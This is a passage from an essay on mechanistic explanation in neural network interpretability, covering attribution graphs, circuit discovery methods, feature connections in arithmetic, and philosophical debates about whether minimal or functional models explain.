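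When no such experiment is available, researchers may have to choose on other grounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same network. The paper proposes comparing explanations by qualities that tend to indicate truth. The most important for choosing between rivals are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was devised), and being hard to vary (small changes to the explanation would make it worse).

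Simplicity is a risky criterion for choosing a mechanism because it can be measured in many ways. If it means having few features active at once, a lookup table is simpler than the Boolean network's real mechanism. Fruitfulness seems safer, since it depends on new evidence.

A network's mistakes are one source of such evidence. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested published kinds of circuit on several language tasks and found that many reproduced the network's correct answers but missed most of its errors. They regard matching the errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. This test could help decide between the two accounts of the Dallas prompt. Suppose Gemma wrongly placed El Paso in New Mexico. If it finds the state first and then the capital, it should answer "Santa Fe" when asked for the capital of the state containing El Paso.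 If it stores cities and capitals as pairs, there is no particular reason to expect that mistake.

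## From one prompt to a general mechanism

A network may answer similar questions in different ways. Gemma might work out the state first when a prompt mentions Dallas, but go straight from the city to the capital when a prompt mentions Chicago. An accurate account of the Dallas answer would then be a poor account of how Gemma names state capitals in general. Philosophers call the mechanism at work on one occasion a token mechanism (unrelated to tokens of text) and the general kind at work on many occasions a type mechanism.

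### How regular a mechanism has to be

Machamer and colleagues defined mechanisms as producing "regular changes" and working the same way under the same conditions, at least for the most part. Bogen objected that a mechanism can produce an effect without producing it regularly. The usual example is the release of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal from one nerve cell to the next. An electrical impulse at the end of a cell can trigger the release, but more often than not it fails to. A defender of regularity could insist that unknown conditions account for every failure, which Bogen calls "an article of faith". Machamer later agreed with Bogen and wanted to drop "regular" from the definition.

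Andersen (2011), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, defends a looser version of the requirement. She argues that regularity lets scientists distinguish a mechanism from surrounding causal processes and generalize from it. On her account, a mechanism that usually fails can still be regular if researchers can identify what interfered each time, or if it succeeds in a consistent share of cases. DesAutels (2011), in *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, takes a middle position, arguing that too few processes would qualify if mechanisms had to be fully regular, but that mechanisms without any regularity would be useless for prediction and intervention.

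The two sides disagree less than it seems, because a mechanism that operates only once can explain that one event but nothing general. *Types of Mechanisms* gives the example of whatever mechanism led to the death of the writer Roland Barthes.

In *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, Krickel argues that any fixed threshold for how often a mechanism must work to explain a general phenomenon, such as half the time, would be arbitrary. She proposes that a mechanism explains a phenomenon if it produces that phenomenon more often than it produces any other, or if the phenomenon comes from that mechanism more often than from any other mechanism. The continued division of damaged cells explains cancer under the second condition. It usually doesn't lead to cancer, but cancer comes from it more often than from any other mechanism.

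Bogen's worry about chance hardly applies to a neural network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) points out that a mechanism can also count as regular if it would probably do the same thing again under all the same conditions. A network with fixed weights meets that standard, since running a prompt twice gives the same internal values apart from rounding. Whether Gemma's mechanism recurs on different prompts is still an open question.

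### What in an attribution graph belongs to its prompt

An attribution graph explains a token mechanism, meaning the mechanism at work in a particular case. Its active features, edge sizes, attention patterns, normalization and error nodes all come from running the model on one prompt, and changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" would require recalculating all of them. At best, then, the graph explains why Gemma answered "Austin" to this prompt.

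The groupings may not carry over to other prompts either. Ameisen and colleagues grouped three "digital" features for the acronym prompt, but we would have no reason to treat those features as one unit in a sentence about digital cameras.

Only the features' read and write directions are the same on every prompt. To find a general mechanism, researchers can either compare what happens on many prompts or work from these fixed directions.

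### Averaging over prompts of different lengths

Averaging across prompts is difficult because the fifth word of one prompt may have a different role from the fifth word of another. Many automatic methods avoid this problem by ignoring position. They add up a connection's importance over all the words in a prompt, then include the connection at every position or at none. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this distorts the result in two ways.

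If a connection has an importance of +100 at one word and −95 at another, its total is 5 and it looks negligible. Even without the −95, it would rank below a connection that scores 12 at each of ten words, which totals 120. In GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked connections for the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Adding up small scores instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%. Rankings made by one method from different samples of the data differed by only about 4%.

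Their remedy is a schema, which divides every prompt in a dataset into labelled stretches of text. (It is a plan for lining up prompts, so it isn't a mechanism schema in the philosophers' sense.) In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" is. The method has four steps:

1. Score every connection at every position in the real prompts.
2. Add up the scores that fall within the same pair of labelled stretches.
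3. Average these totals over the dataset and choose a circuit from the averages.
4. Translate the circuit back into positions in each prompt and test whether it preserves the network's behaviour.

Haklay and colleagues tested this on two language networks and three tasks. At a given size, their circuits preserved more of the behaviour than circuits that ignored position. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people.

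An average can still hide the difference between one mechanism and two. A connection with an importance of 1 on every prompt has the same average as a connection with an importance of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest. The formula also averages positive and negative scores, so a connection that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half could have an average near zero. Testing the circuit on each prompt separately would reveal some of these cases, if researchers look at how the results vary as well as their average.

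These circuits consist of large components such as attention heads, which are the same on every prompt and so can be averaged across prompts. Transcoder features are harder to average. The Dallas prompt activates a Texas feature and the Oakland prompt activates a California feature, so averaging each feature separately would give both a small value and miss that they have the same role.

### Grouping features by their role

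Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use rules to assign roles to features. They start from the attribution graph for one prompt in Gemma-2-2B and have a language model write four or five short probe prompts about the same concepts. Then they record which words each feature responds to across the probes.

One feature in layer 20 shows why the extra prompts help. On the Dallas prompt it peaked at "is", so it might have detected that word. On the probes it also peaked at "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". Under the rules, its label is therefore "Say (capital)". Other features are named after the word or concept they respond to, and features with the same role and name form a group.

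For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". The resulting graph scores 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A hand-labelled version has 21 features in five groups and scores 0.70 and 0.30. A graph with over 20 times as many features ought to score higher, so the scores don't show that the automatic groups are better.

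Intervening on Gemma is the more useful test. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and counted a success if Gemma's continuation contained the start of the second state's capital. With Dallas as the target, the intervention worked for 40 of the other 49 states using the automatic groups and for 38 using the human groups. The two results aren't independent, because the human labels covered only the Dallas graph, so the groups to suppress came from the automatic rules in both cases. Intervening on random features from the same layers never worked.

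They then applied the same rules to other kinds of question:

| Question | Swaps tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

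The labels clearly pick out features that matter, at least for the first two kinds of question. But the results are weaker evidence that Gemma always finds the state before the capital. Birardi and Paulo could change the city, state or answer groups, or any combination, and they counted the best of the seven results for each pair. If a swap failed, they also searched for a strength that worked. Random features got the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but amplifying features that promote "Austin" would probably produce "Austin" however Gemma normally finds capitals. The share of swaps that succeed when only the state groups change would be better evidence about the middle step.

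The grouping rules also left out 724 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph, or 61%. The remaining features form something close to a mechanism schema, with slots for a city, a state and a capital that are filled differently in each graph. The schema doesn't show whether the omitted features do the same thing on every prompt.

### Reading the connections from the weights

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), part of the influence between two features doesn't depend on the prompt. If feature s reads at layer ℓ_s and feature t at a later layer ℓ_t, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between them as

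V = (d_{s,ℓ_s} + … + d_{s,ℓ_t − 1}) · r_t.

The bracketed term sums everything s writes before t reads. Its dot product with t's read direction is the effect on t per unit of s's activation. In the worked example, the virtual weight from the Houston feature to the Austin feature is (0.1, −0.5) · (2, 1) = −0.3. Multiplying this by the Houston feature's activation of 2 gives the edge of −0.6.

A virtual weight covers only influence that stays at one token position. It leaves out edges that run through attention, such as the Texas feature's edge from "Dallas" to "in", which brings information about the city to the position where Gemma answers. Researchers could calculate a similar weight for each chain of heads, but the influence would still vary with the attention pattern.

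Ameisen and colleagues describe a bigger difficulty, interference. Millions of features share a stream with at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Suppose a feature has a million possible inputs, with chance weights that are typically about 0.02. The largest would be about 0.1, which could easily exceed a weight the transcoder uses. If the two features are never active on the same text, that weight has no effect. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the strongest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

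One remedy is to use data on which features are active together. On any token, s adds V a_s to t's input, where a_s is its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues averaged this contribution over many tokens, counting it only where t was active. Ameisen and colleagues instead weight each token by t's own activation, because weak activations are often hard to interpret. The weighted average is

TWERA = E[a_t × V a_s] / E[a_t] = V × E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t],

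where E means the average over all tokens. V comes out of the average because it is the same everywhere. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.

If V is 0.5, the mean product of the two activations is 0.04 and the mean activation of t is 0.02, then TWERA is 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.02 = 1.0. The ratio of the two means is 2, which is the typical activation of s when t is active, so s typically adds 1.0 to t's input. Two features that are never active together get a TWERA of 0 even if their virtual weight is 5, which removes the interference. Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable.

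The correction creates two problems. A pair with a virtual weight of only 0.02 also gets a TWERA of 1.0 if s typically has an activation of 50 when t is active. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, in which the ranking depends mostly on which features occur together. TWERA can also miss inhibition. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, so the score is 0 however strong the inhibition is. This would hide connections like the one in Haiku where features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer.

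The two measures correspond roughly to the two meanings of regularity. A virtual weight describes how s would affect t if s were active, whether or not s is ever active when t matters. TWERA describes what usually happens on a particular collection of text, so legal documents and recipes would give different scores for the same transcoder.

### Every sum of two numbers below 100

Ameisen and colleagues avoid much of the interference by studying only addition. They gave Haiku and the 18-layer network all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. For the 18-layer network this left 2,931 features, few enough to examine the virtual weights without a co-activation correction.

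This is the best worked example of a type-level account built from a replacement model, partly because the researchers could check each feature on every sum in the set. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid with *a* on one axis and *b* on the other. A feature for sums near 90 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a particular pair of last digits as a lattice of dots. The grid completely describes the feature on this set of prompts, so nobody has to guess from a few examples.

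The connections had a pattern that matched the graph for 36+59:

- "Add" features detect one of the two numbers, its last digit or its rough size.
- "Lookup table" features respond to a combination, such as a first number that ends in 6 and a second that ends in 9.
- "Sum" features respond to a property of the answer, such as ending in 5 or being about 92.

Many of the intermediate features also affect the answer directly. The feature for 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5, and features for a rough range promote answers in that range. Almost none of the features represent the exact answer until the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the networks, as seen through the CLT, combine several rules of thumb rather than follow a single procedure.

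The lookup features have unusual support, because simple arithmetic shows that some intermediate step is needed. Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each number and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Its totals for 1+4 and 2+3 must have the same sum as its totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. So if the unit is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which equals 5. No single unit of this kind can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

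Ameisen and colleagues apply this argument to the network's neurons as well as to the CLT's features. The argument wouldn't hold for gated neurons, which multiply two readings. Even where it holds, it shows only that an intermediate step exists, and that step need not be a table of last digits.

Other researchers reached partly similar results without a CLT. Nikankin and colleagues had already found sets of rules of thumb by studying neurons, which are real parts of a network. Kantamneni and Tegmark found directions that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, and the network kept much of its accuracy when they preserved only those directions. Ameisen and colleagues' features also separate rough size from exact remainder, but they say that features for answers starting with fixed digits don't fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's description. They don't claim that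 the CLT divides up the computation in the simplest way.

The rule for choosing features also favours general ones. A feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 could be active on 100 of the 10,000 sums. A feature specific to 36+59 would be active on only one, so the cut-off of ten would exclude it. Even if Haiku had memorised many individual sums, this overview of its connections would probably not show them.

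### When "the network adds by two parallel paths" is warranted

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues report interventions on Haiku only for 36+59, where suppressing a last digit left the features for the rough size mostly intact. The evidence from all 10,000 sums concerns which features are active and how the CLT connects them. So researchers have good reason to say that Haiku's answer to 36+59 depends on two separable routes, and that the CLT has the same arrangement for other sums written this way. The claim that Haiku adds by two parallel paths is about a general mechanism in the network, so it requires interventions on many more sums.

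A suitable test would draw sums at random, suppress the last-digit features and count how often the last digit changes while the rest of the answer stays about right. It would also suppress the size features and count how often the answer's size changes while the last digit stays right. It would report separate results for the 100 prompts, out of 10,000, that add two single-digit numbers, because a network might well have memorised those answers.

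Under Krickel's second comparison, the two-path claim would be true if the two-path mechanism produced more of the correct answers than any other did. This standard is lenient, because two paths would still explain Haiku's addition if they produced 40% of the correct answers and two other mechanisms produced 30% each. Krickel allows a phenomenon to have several mechanisms if each works in its own context, as insect eyes and other animals' eyes do. For Haiku, it would be more informative to report the 40% and say which sums those are.

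The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide the mechanism. Adding 36 and 59 uses a different lookup feature from adding 12 and 34, so the two sums share a mechanism only if we describe the step as "look up the last digits". The number of paths depends on the same choice. Ameisen and colleagues describe three major paths for 36+59, with one for the last digit and two, one more precise than the other, for the size of the answer. Merging the size paths to count two in total is reasonable if interventions can't separate them, but Ameisen and colleagues don't report testing whether they work independently.

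## Explanations that do not map onto a mechanism

An account of how Haiku adds becomes more general when it omits details that differ between sums. Some philosophers go much further and argue that a model can explain a phenomenon even if none of its variables stands for a part of the system. The 3M requirement says that a model's variables and dependencies must correspond to a mechanism's components and causal relations. If these philosophers are right, it applies to only some explanations, and a transcoder whose features match nothing in Gemma might still explain something about Gemma.

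### What a computation is good for

Many cells in the part of the brain that first processes vision respond best to a bar at one angle. If a vertical bar excites a cell, adding a horizontal bar on top of it weakens the response, even though the horizontal bar alone does little to the cell. David Heeger's normalization model of 1992 accounts for this by dividing each cell's excitation E by the total excitation of the cells around it, including its own:

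response = E / (σ² + sum of E over the local cells),

where σ² is a constant. Suppose σ² is 10 and the vertical bar gives the cell an excitation of 10. With no other cell active, the response is 10/20 = 0.5. If the horizontal bar gives the neighbouring cells a total excitation of 20, the response falls to 10/40 = 0.25.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, recounts the search for a mechanism behind the normalization equation. In 1994 Carandini and Heeger proposed a type of inhibition that depends on the chemical GABA. Their proposal implied that blocking GABA should abolish normalization, but it did not. The same equation also fit data on smell in flies, the retina, hearing and attention, apparently through different mechanisms. By 2012 Carandini and Heeger no longer treated the equation as a description of a mechanism. They called it a canonical neural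 computation, an operation that the brain performs in many places by different means.

Many systems may have converged on normalization because it reduces redundancy between cells. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike, so without normalization, cells that respond to them would send similar signals. Simulations by Schwartz and Simoncelli showed that normalization makes the cells' responses more independent, so that together they convey more information. Chirimuuta calls this an efficient coding explanation.

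The normalization equation might still pass as a rough description of inhibition, so her cleaner example is the Gabor model. It describes a visual cell's receptive field as a wave multiplied by a bell curve, and none of its parameters refers to a cell or a circuit. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, it only fits the data, like the difference-of-Gaussians model. But the Gabor function minimises the combined uncertainty about where a pattern is and how finely spaced its stripes are, so a cell with this receptive field carries information about both efficiently. This explanation also implies that if an animal needed to know only the position of things, its receptive fields should have a different shape, though nobody has observed such a case.

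Kaplan rejects this conclusion in a later chapter, *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*. A mechanist can give one explanation of normalization in the fly and another in the cat, but the two together don't explain why it occurs in both. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver replied differently in 2011. They argue that a description of how information flows through a system limits which structures could carry it, and that only research on the brain can show whether such structures exist. They therefore count computational models as mechanism sketches.

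That reply saves the requirement by weakening it. Almost any accurate model rules out some mechanisms. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation for finger movements rules out every mechanism that would make people switch from in-phase to anti-phase as they speed up, yet Kaplan and Craver deny that it explains anything. If limiting the possible mechanisms is enough to make a model a sketch, they need another reason to deny that the equation is one.

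Chirimuuta successfully argues that not every explanation in neuroscience describes a mechanism. Her argument is much weaker against requiring a mechanism in explanations of *how* something works, and she doesn't claim otherwise. She compares the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanations to the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between the immediate causes of a trait and the evolutionary reasons for it. Efficient coding explains a system's actual design only if some process, such as evolution or learning, tends to push the system towards the optimum. Chirimuuta assumes that such processes exist and leaves their details to others.

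### Why different systems behave alike

In 1948 Hodgkin injected currents of different strengths into crab neurons. Some, now called class I, fired very slowly at weak currents and steadily faster as the current rose. Others started firing at a fairly high rate, which hardly changed as the current rose. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, notes that researchers have since found class I firing in very different cells, including most neurons of the mammalian cortex. There are over 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically uses more than a dozen types of ion channel.

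Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell found in 1986 what models of these cells have in common. In each, firing starts in the same way, when the resting state disappears from the cycle that the neuron then runs through. They proved that any model with this feature can be converted into a single equation:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r.

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and r is the strength of the input. If r is negative, θ comes to rest. If r is positive, θ keeps cycling, and each cycle is one impulse. The firing rate is √r/π, which is about 0.03 when r is 0.01 and about 0.06 when r is 0.04. The rate therefore rises continuously from zero, as in class I neurons.

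The equation fails the 3M requirement because θ describes the whole cell and r comes from outside it. Craver would call it a black box that relates input to output. Ross partly agrees, allowing that the equation alone might only describe or predict, but she thinks it explains when combined with the proof that models of such different cells all reduce to it. A detailed model of one crab neuron would instead explain why that neuron fires as it does.

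*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) argues that a minimal model explains real systems because there is a story about why the details that distinguish them are irrelevant, not because it has features in common with them. One example is a simulated fluid whose particles sit on a hexagonal grid and move one step at a time in one of six directions. When some collide with a total momentum of zero, their directions turn by 60 degrees. Over thousands of particles and steps, the average flow looks much like that of a real fluid, although no real fluid is made this way.

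The account of irrelevant details comes from the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly replaces small blocks of a system with a summary of each block. If two systems end up in the same state after enough rounds, they belong to the same universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues that scientists often look for a minimal model in the right universality class rather than causes the systems share.

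Their other example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. When males are scarce, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren, and males become less scarce. The reverse happens when females are scarce. If raising a son takes C_M in resources and raising a daughter takes C_F, the share of daughters among births settles at C_M/(C_M + C_F). That share is one half if sons and daughters take equal resources, and two thirds if sons take twice as much. The argument doesn't depend on how any particular species finds its mates.

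Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, accepts that these models explain but disputes why. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. Roundness explains the rolling even if nobody has explained why colour makes no difference or how such different objects all came to be round. If an explanation also had to explain whatever it appealed to, it would never end. He argues that the simulated fluid explains real fluids because they share three features: particles affect only their neighbours, nothing is lost in collisions, and the fluid behaves the same in every direction. Liquid crystals support this, because their particles are often rod-shaped, so direction matters, and the standard fluid equations don't fit them without modification.

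Povich seems to be right about what explains the phenomena, and proofs of irrelevance are still valuable for finding the features that matter. But his defence gives up much of what Kaplan and Craver wanted. He thinks mechanistic accounts probably can't cover these models, since behaving the same in every direction is neither a part of a fluid nor a cause of its flow. On his replacement account, a model explains by accurately representing whatever the phenomenon depends on, causally or otherwise, so that people can work out what would have happened if things had been different. This removes the requirement for components from clause (a) and for causes from clause (b). A model must still correspond to something real, which excludes the flagpole formula. His account could probably cover Ross's neurons too, with the shared way of starting to fire as the feature that matters.

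### Functional parts and mathematical facts

Psychologists often explain abilities by proposing parts that have a function but no known location. For example, they might propose a short-term store that holds only a few items to explain why people forget a phone number when interrupted. Daniel Weiskopf argued in 2011 that such models count as explanations. Chirimuuta quotes his view that categories defined by function are "recurrent building blocks of cognitive systems" and explain abilities without reference to particular structures.

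Piccinini and Craver reply that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch. The short-term store is a placeholder, and the explanation improves when researchers find what does the storing. But the store could be spread over many groups of cells that also do other things. A mechanist can accept the whole collection as one component, much as a feature could correspond to a dozen neurons. This makes clause (a) easier to satisfy, though, and without some limit on which collections count, a researcher could find a "store" almost anywhere. Similarly, with unrestricted alignment maps, a researcher could find almost any algorithm in a network.

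The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2013 that some explanations depend on mathematical necessity. A mother with 23 strawberries can't share them equally among three children without cutting any, however she hands them out, because 23 isn't divisible by three. Philippe Huneman (2010) made a related case for topological explanations, which are based on the pattern of connections in a system. Suppose most species in a food web have two or three links to others and a few have fifty. Whatever the species are, the web will usually survive the loss of one picked at random, but it may collapse if it loses one of the highly connected ones.

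Craver argues in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016) that mathematics doesn't determine which fact explains which. If three children can't share some strawberries equally, it follows that the number of strawberries isn't a multiple of three, but the failure to share doesn't explain the number. The direction of explanation has to come from something in the world, as it does when a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. A network diagram also has to represent the right kind of connection. A diagram of a food web can explain why the web survives if its links represent one species eating another, but not if they only record which populations rise and fall together.

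This works well for the food web and doesn't weaken the requirement, because clause (a) already covers how a mechanism is organised. It works less well for the strawberries. The number 23 is a real property of the situation, but the fact that it isn't divisible by three doesn't cause anything in the way a sodium current does. To include that case, a mechanist would need something like Povich's non-causal dependence.

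### Explaining a network by its training

Some existing explanations of neural networks don't describe a circuit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that researchers are converging on a theory of how networks learn, which it calls learning mechanics. The theory aims to predict coarse statistics of training, such as a network's average error, from mathematical principles. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology.

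The edge of stability, one of the regularities they list, is an example of such an explanation. Gradient descent, the simplest kind of training, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error, by an amount proportional to a step size η. Suppose the error along one direction is s w²/2, where w is the distance from the best value and s is the curvature. Each step then multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.01 and s is 150, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the best value but lands closer to it. If s is 220, the factor is −1.2 and each step lands farther away. The threshold is s = 2/η, which is 200 here.

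In many experiments, the largest curvature rises during training until it is close to this value, then hovers around it. The step size therefore helps explain how sharply the error curves around the finished network, and halving the step should roughly double the curvature. The calculation explains why the curvature can't stay far above this value, but not why it rises to it.

This counts only slightly against the 3M requirement. Researchers set the step size, and changing it changes the result, so a mechanist could accept this as a causal explanation of training. But it doesn't explain how the trained network reaches an answer. Simon and colleagues say explicitly that their theory should sacrifice detail for insight, so it probably won't show whether Gemma gets to "Austin" through Texas.

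*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts explanations along four axes: the level of organisation they describe, the mode of analysis, the period they cover, and how widely they generalise. It applies the scheme to research on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it starts to get new ones right. The small network that learned modular addition with Fourier transforms is a standard case. A full account of its finished circuit would explain how it adds but could leave open why it took so long to generalise. A theory of training might explain the delay and apply equally to a network that learned a different circuit.

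### Could an unfaithful replacement model still explain?

Suppose a replacement model predicts Gemma's answers well but its features correspond to nothing in Gemma. None of the philosophers above discusses this case, so what follows extends their arguments to it.

To defend the surrogate as a minimal model, a researcher would need a pattern that many networks share. For example, language networks of different designs might all tend to name a country's largest city when asked for its capital. She would then have to identify the factors this mistake depends on, such as how often large cities appear in the training text, and show that the surrogate shares them. She would also need a reason to think that exchanging neurons for features makes no difference to the mistake. Good agreement between a transcoder and its network doesn't provide one, since researchers trained the transcoder to agree,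 whereas the grid of particles was never fitted to a particular glass of water. A transcoder with a million features for one layer also seems too complex to be a minimal model.

The toy network that packs five properties into two numbers is a better candidate because, like an efficient coding explanation, it shows what a network gains from superposition. Applying it to Gemma would still require evidence that Gemma faces the same trade-off. The sparsity of a transcoder's features isn't enough evidence, because it comes from a penalty that the researchers chose.

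On a functional reading, a researcher would claim only that Gemma has a step that computes the state, wherever in the network that happens. She wouldn't have to find a neuron for each feature, but she would have to show, for many cities, that changing the result of that step while leaving the city alone changes the capital Gemma names. This relaxes clause (a), but clause (b) still applies to the steps. The cross-layer transcoder trained on the Boolean network would fail because it skips the network's intermediate step. Likewise, if a researcher gives a topological explanation, such as that Gemma's answer is robust because many parallel paths lead to "Austin", those paths have to be in Gemma.

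The Boolean network's transcoder does support one claim, which is what the answer would have been if one of the inputs had been different. It gets this right for all 16 inputs. Because the answer depends on the inputs, Povich's account seems to allow that this is slightly explanatory. But a table of the 16 answers gives the same information, and most people would say that such a table only states what needs explaining.

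An explanation can be useful even if its functional claim is false. Birardi and Paulo could usually make Gemma name a different state capital by intervening on groups of features. Someone who only wants to change Gemma's answers can use this method and judge it by its success rate, which could be the same whether or not Gemma has a Texas step.

Some philosophers would set a different standard for explanation. According to Chirimuuta, Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argued in 2008 that prediction and unification are enough, so a replacement model that predicted Gemma's behavior on many kinds of prompt might already count as an explanation. Ross also rejects the strict mechanist view, but she thinks arguments from predictive success are still open to the objection that the models only predict. Her own example avoids this objection because the proof shows why the details of each neuron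 don't matter, but nobody has a comparable proof for transcoders.

Williams and colleagues list detecting deception as one aim that a way of dividing up a network might serve. A detector for deceptive answers only needs to flag them reliably, and its users can test that by counting its mistakes. If they also want to know whether it will keep working after further training, they have a reason to care what its features depend on in the network.
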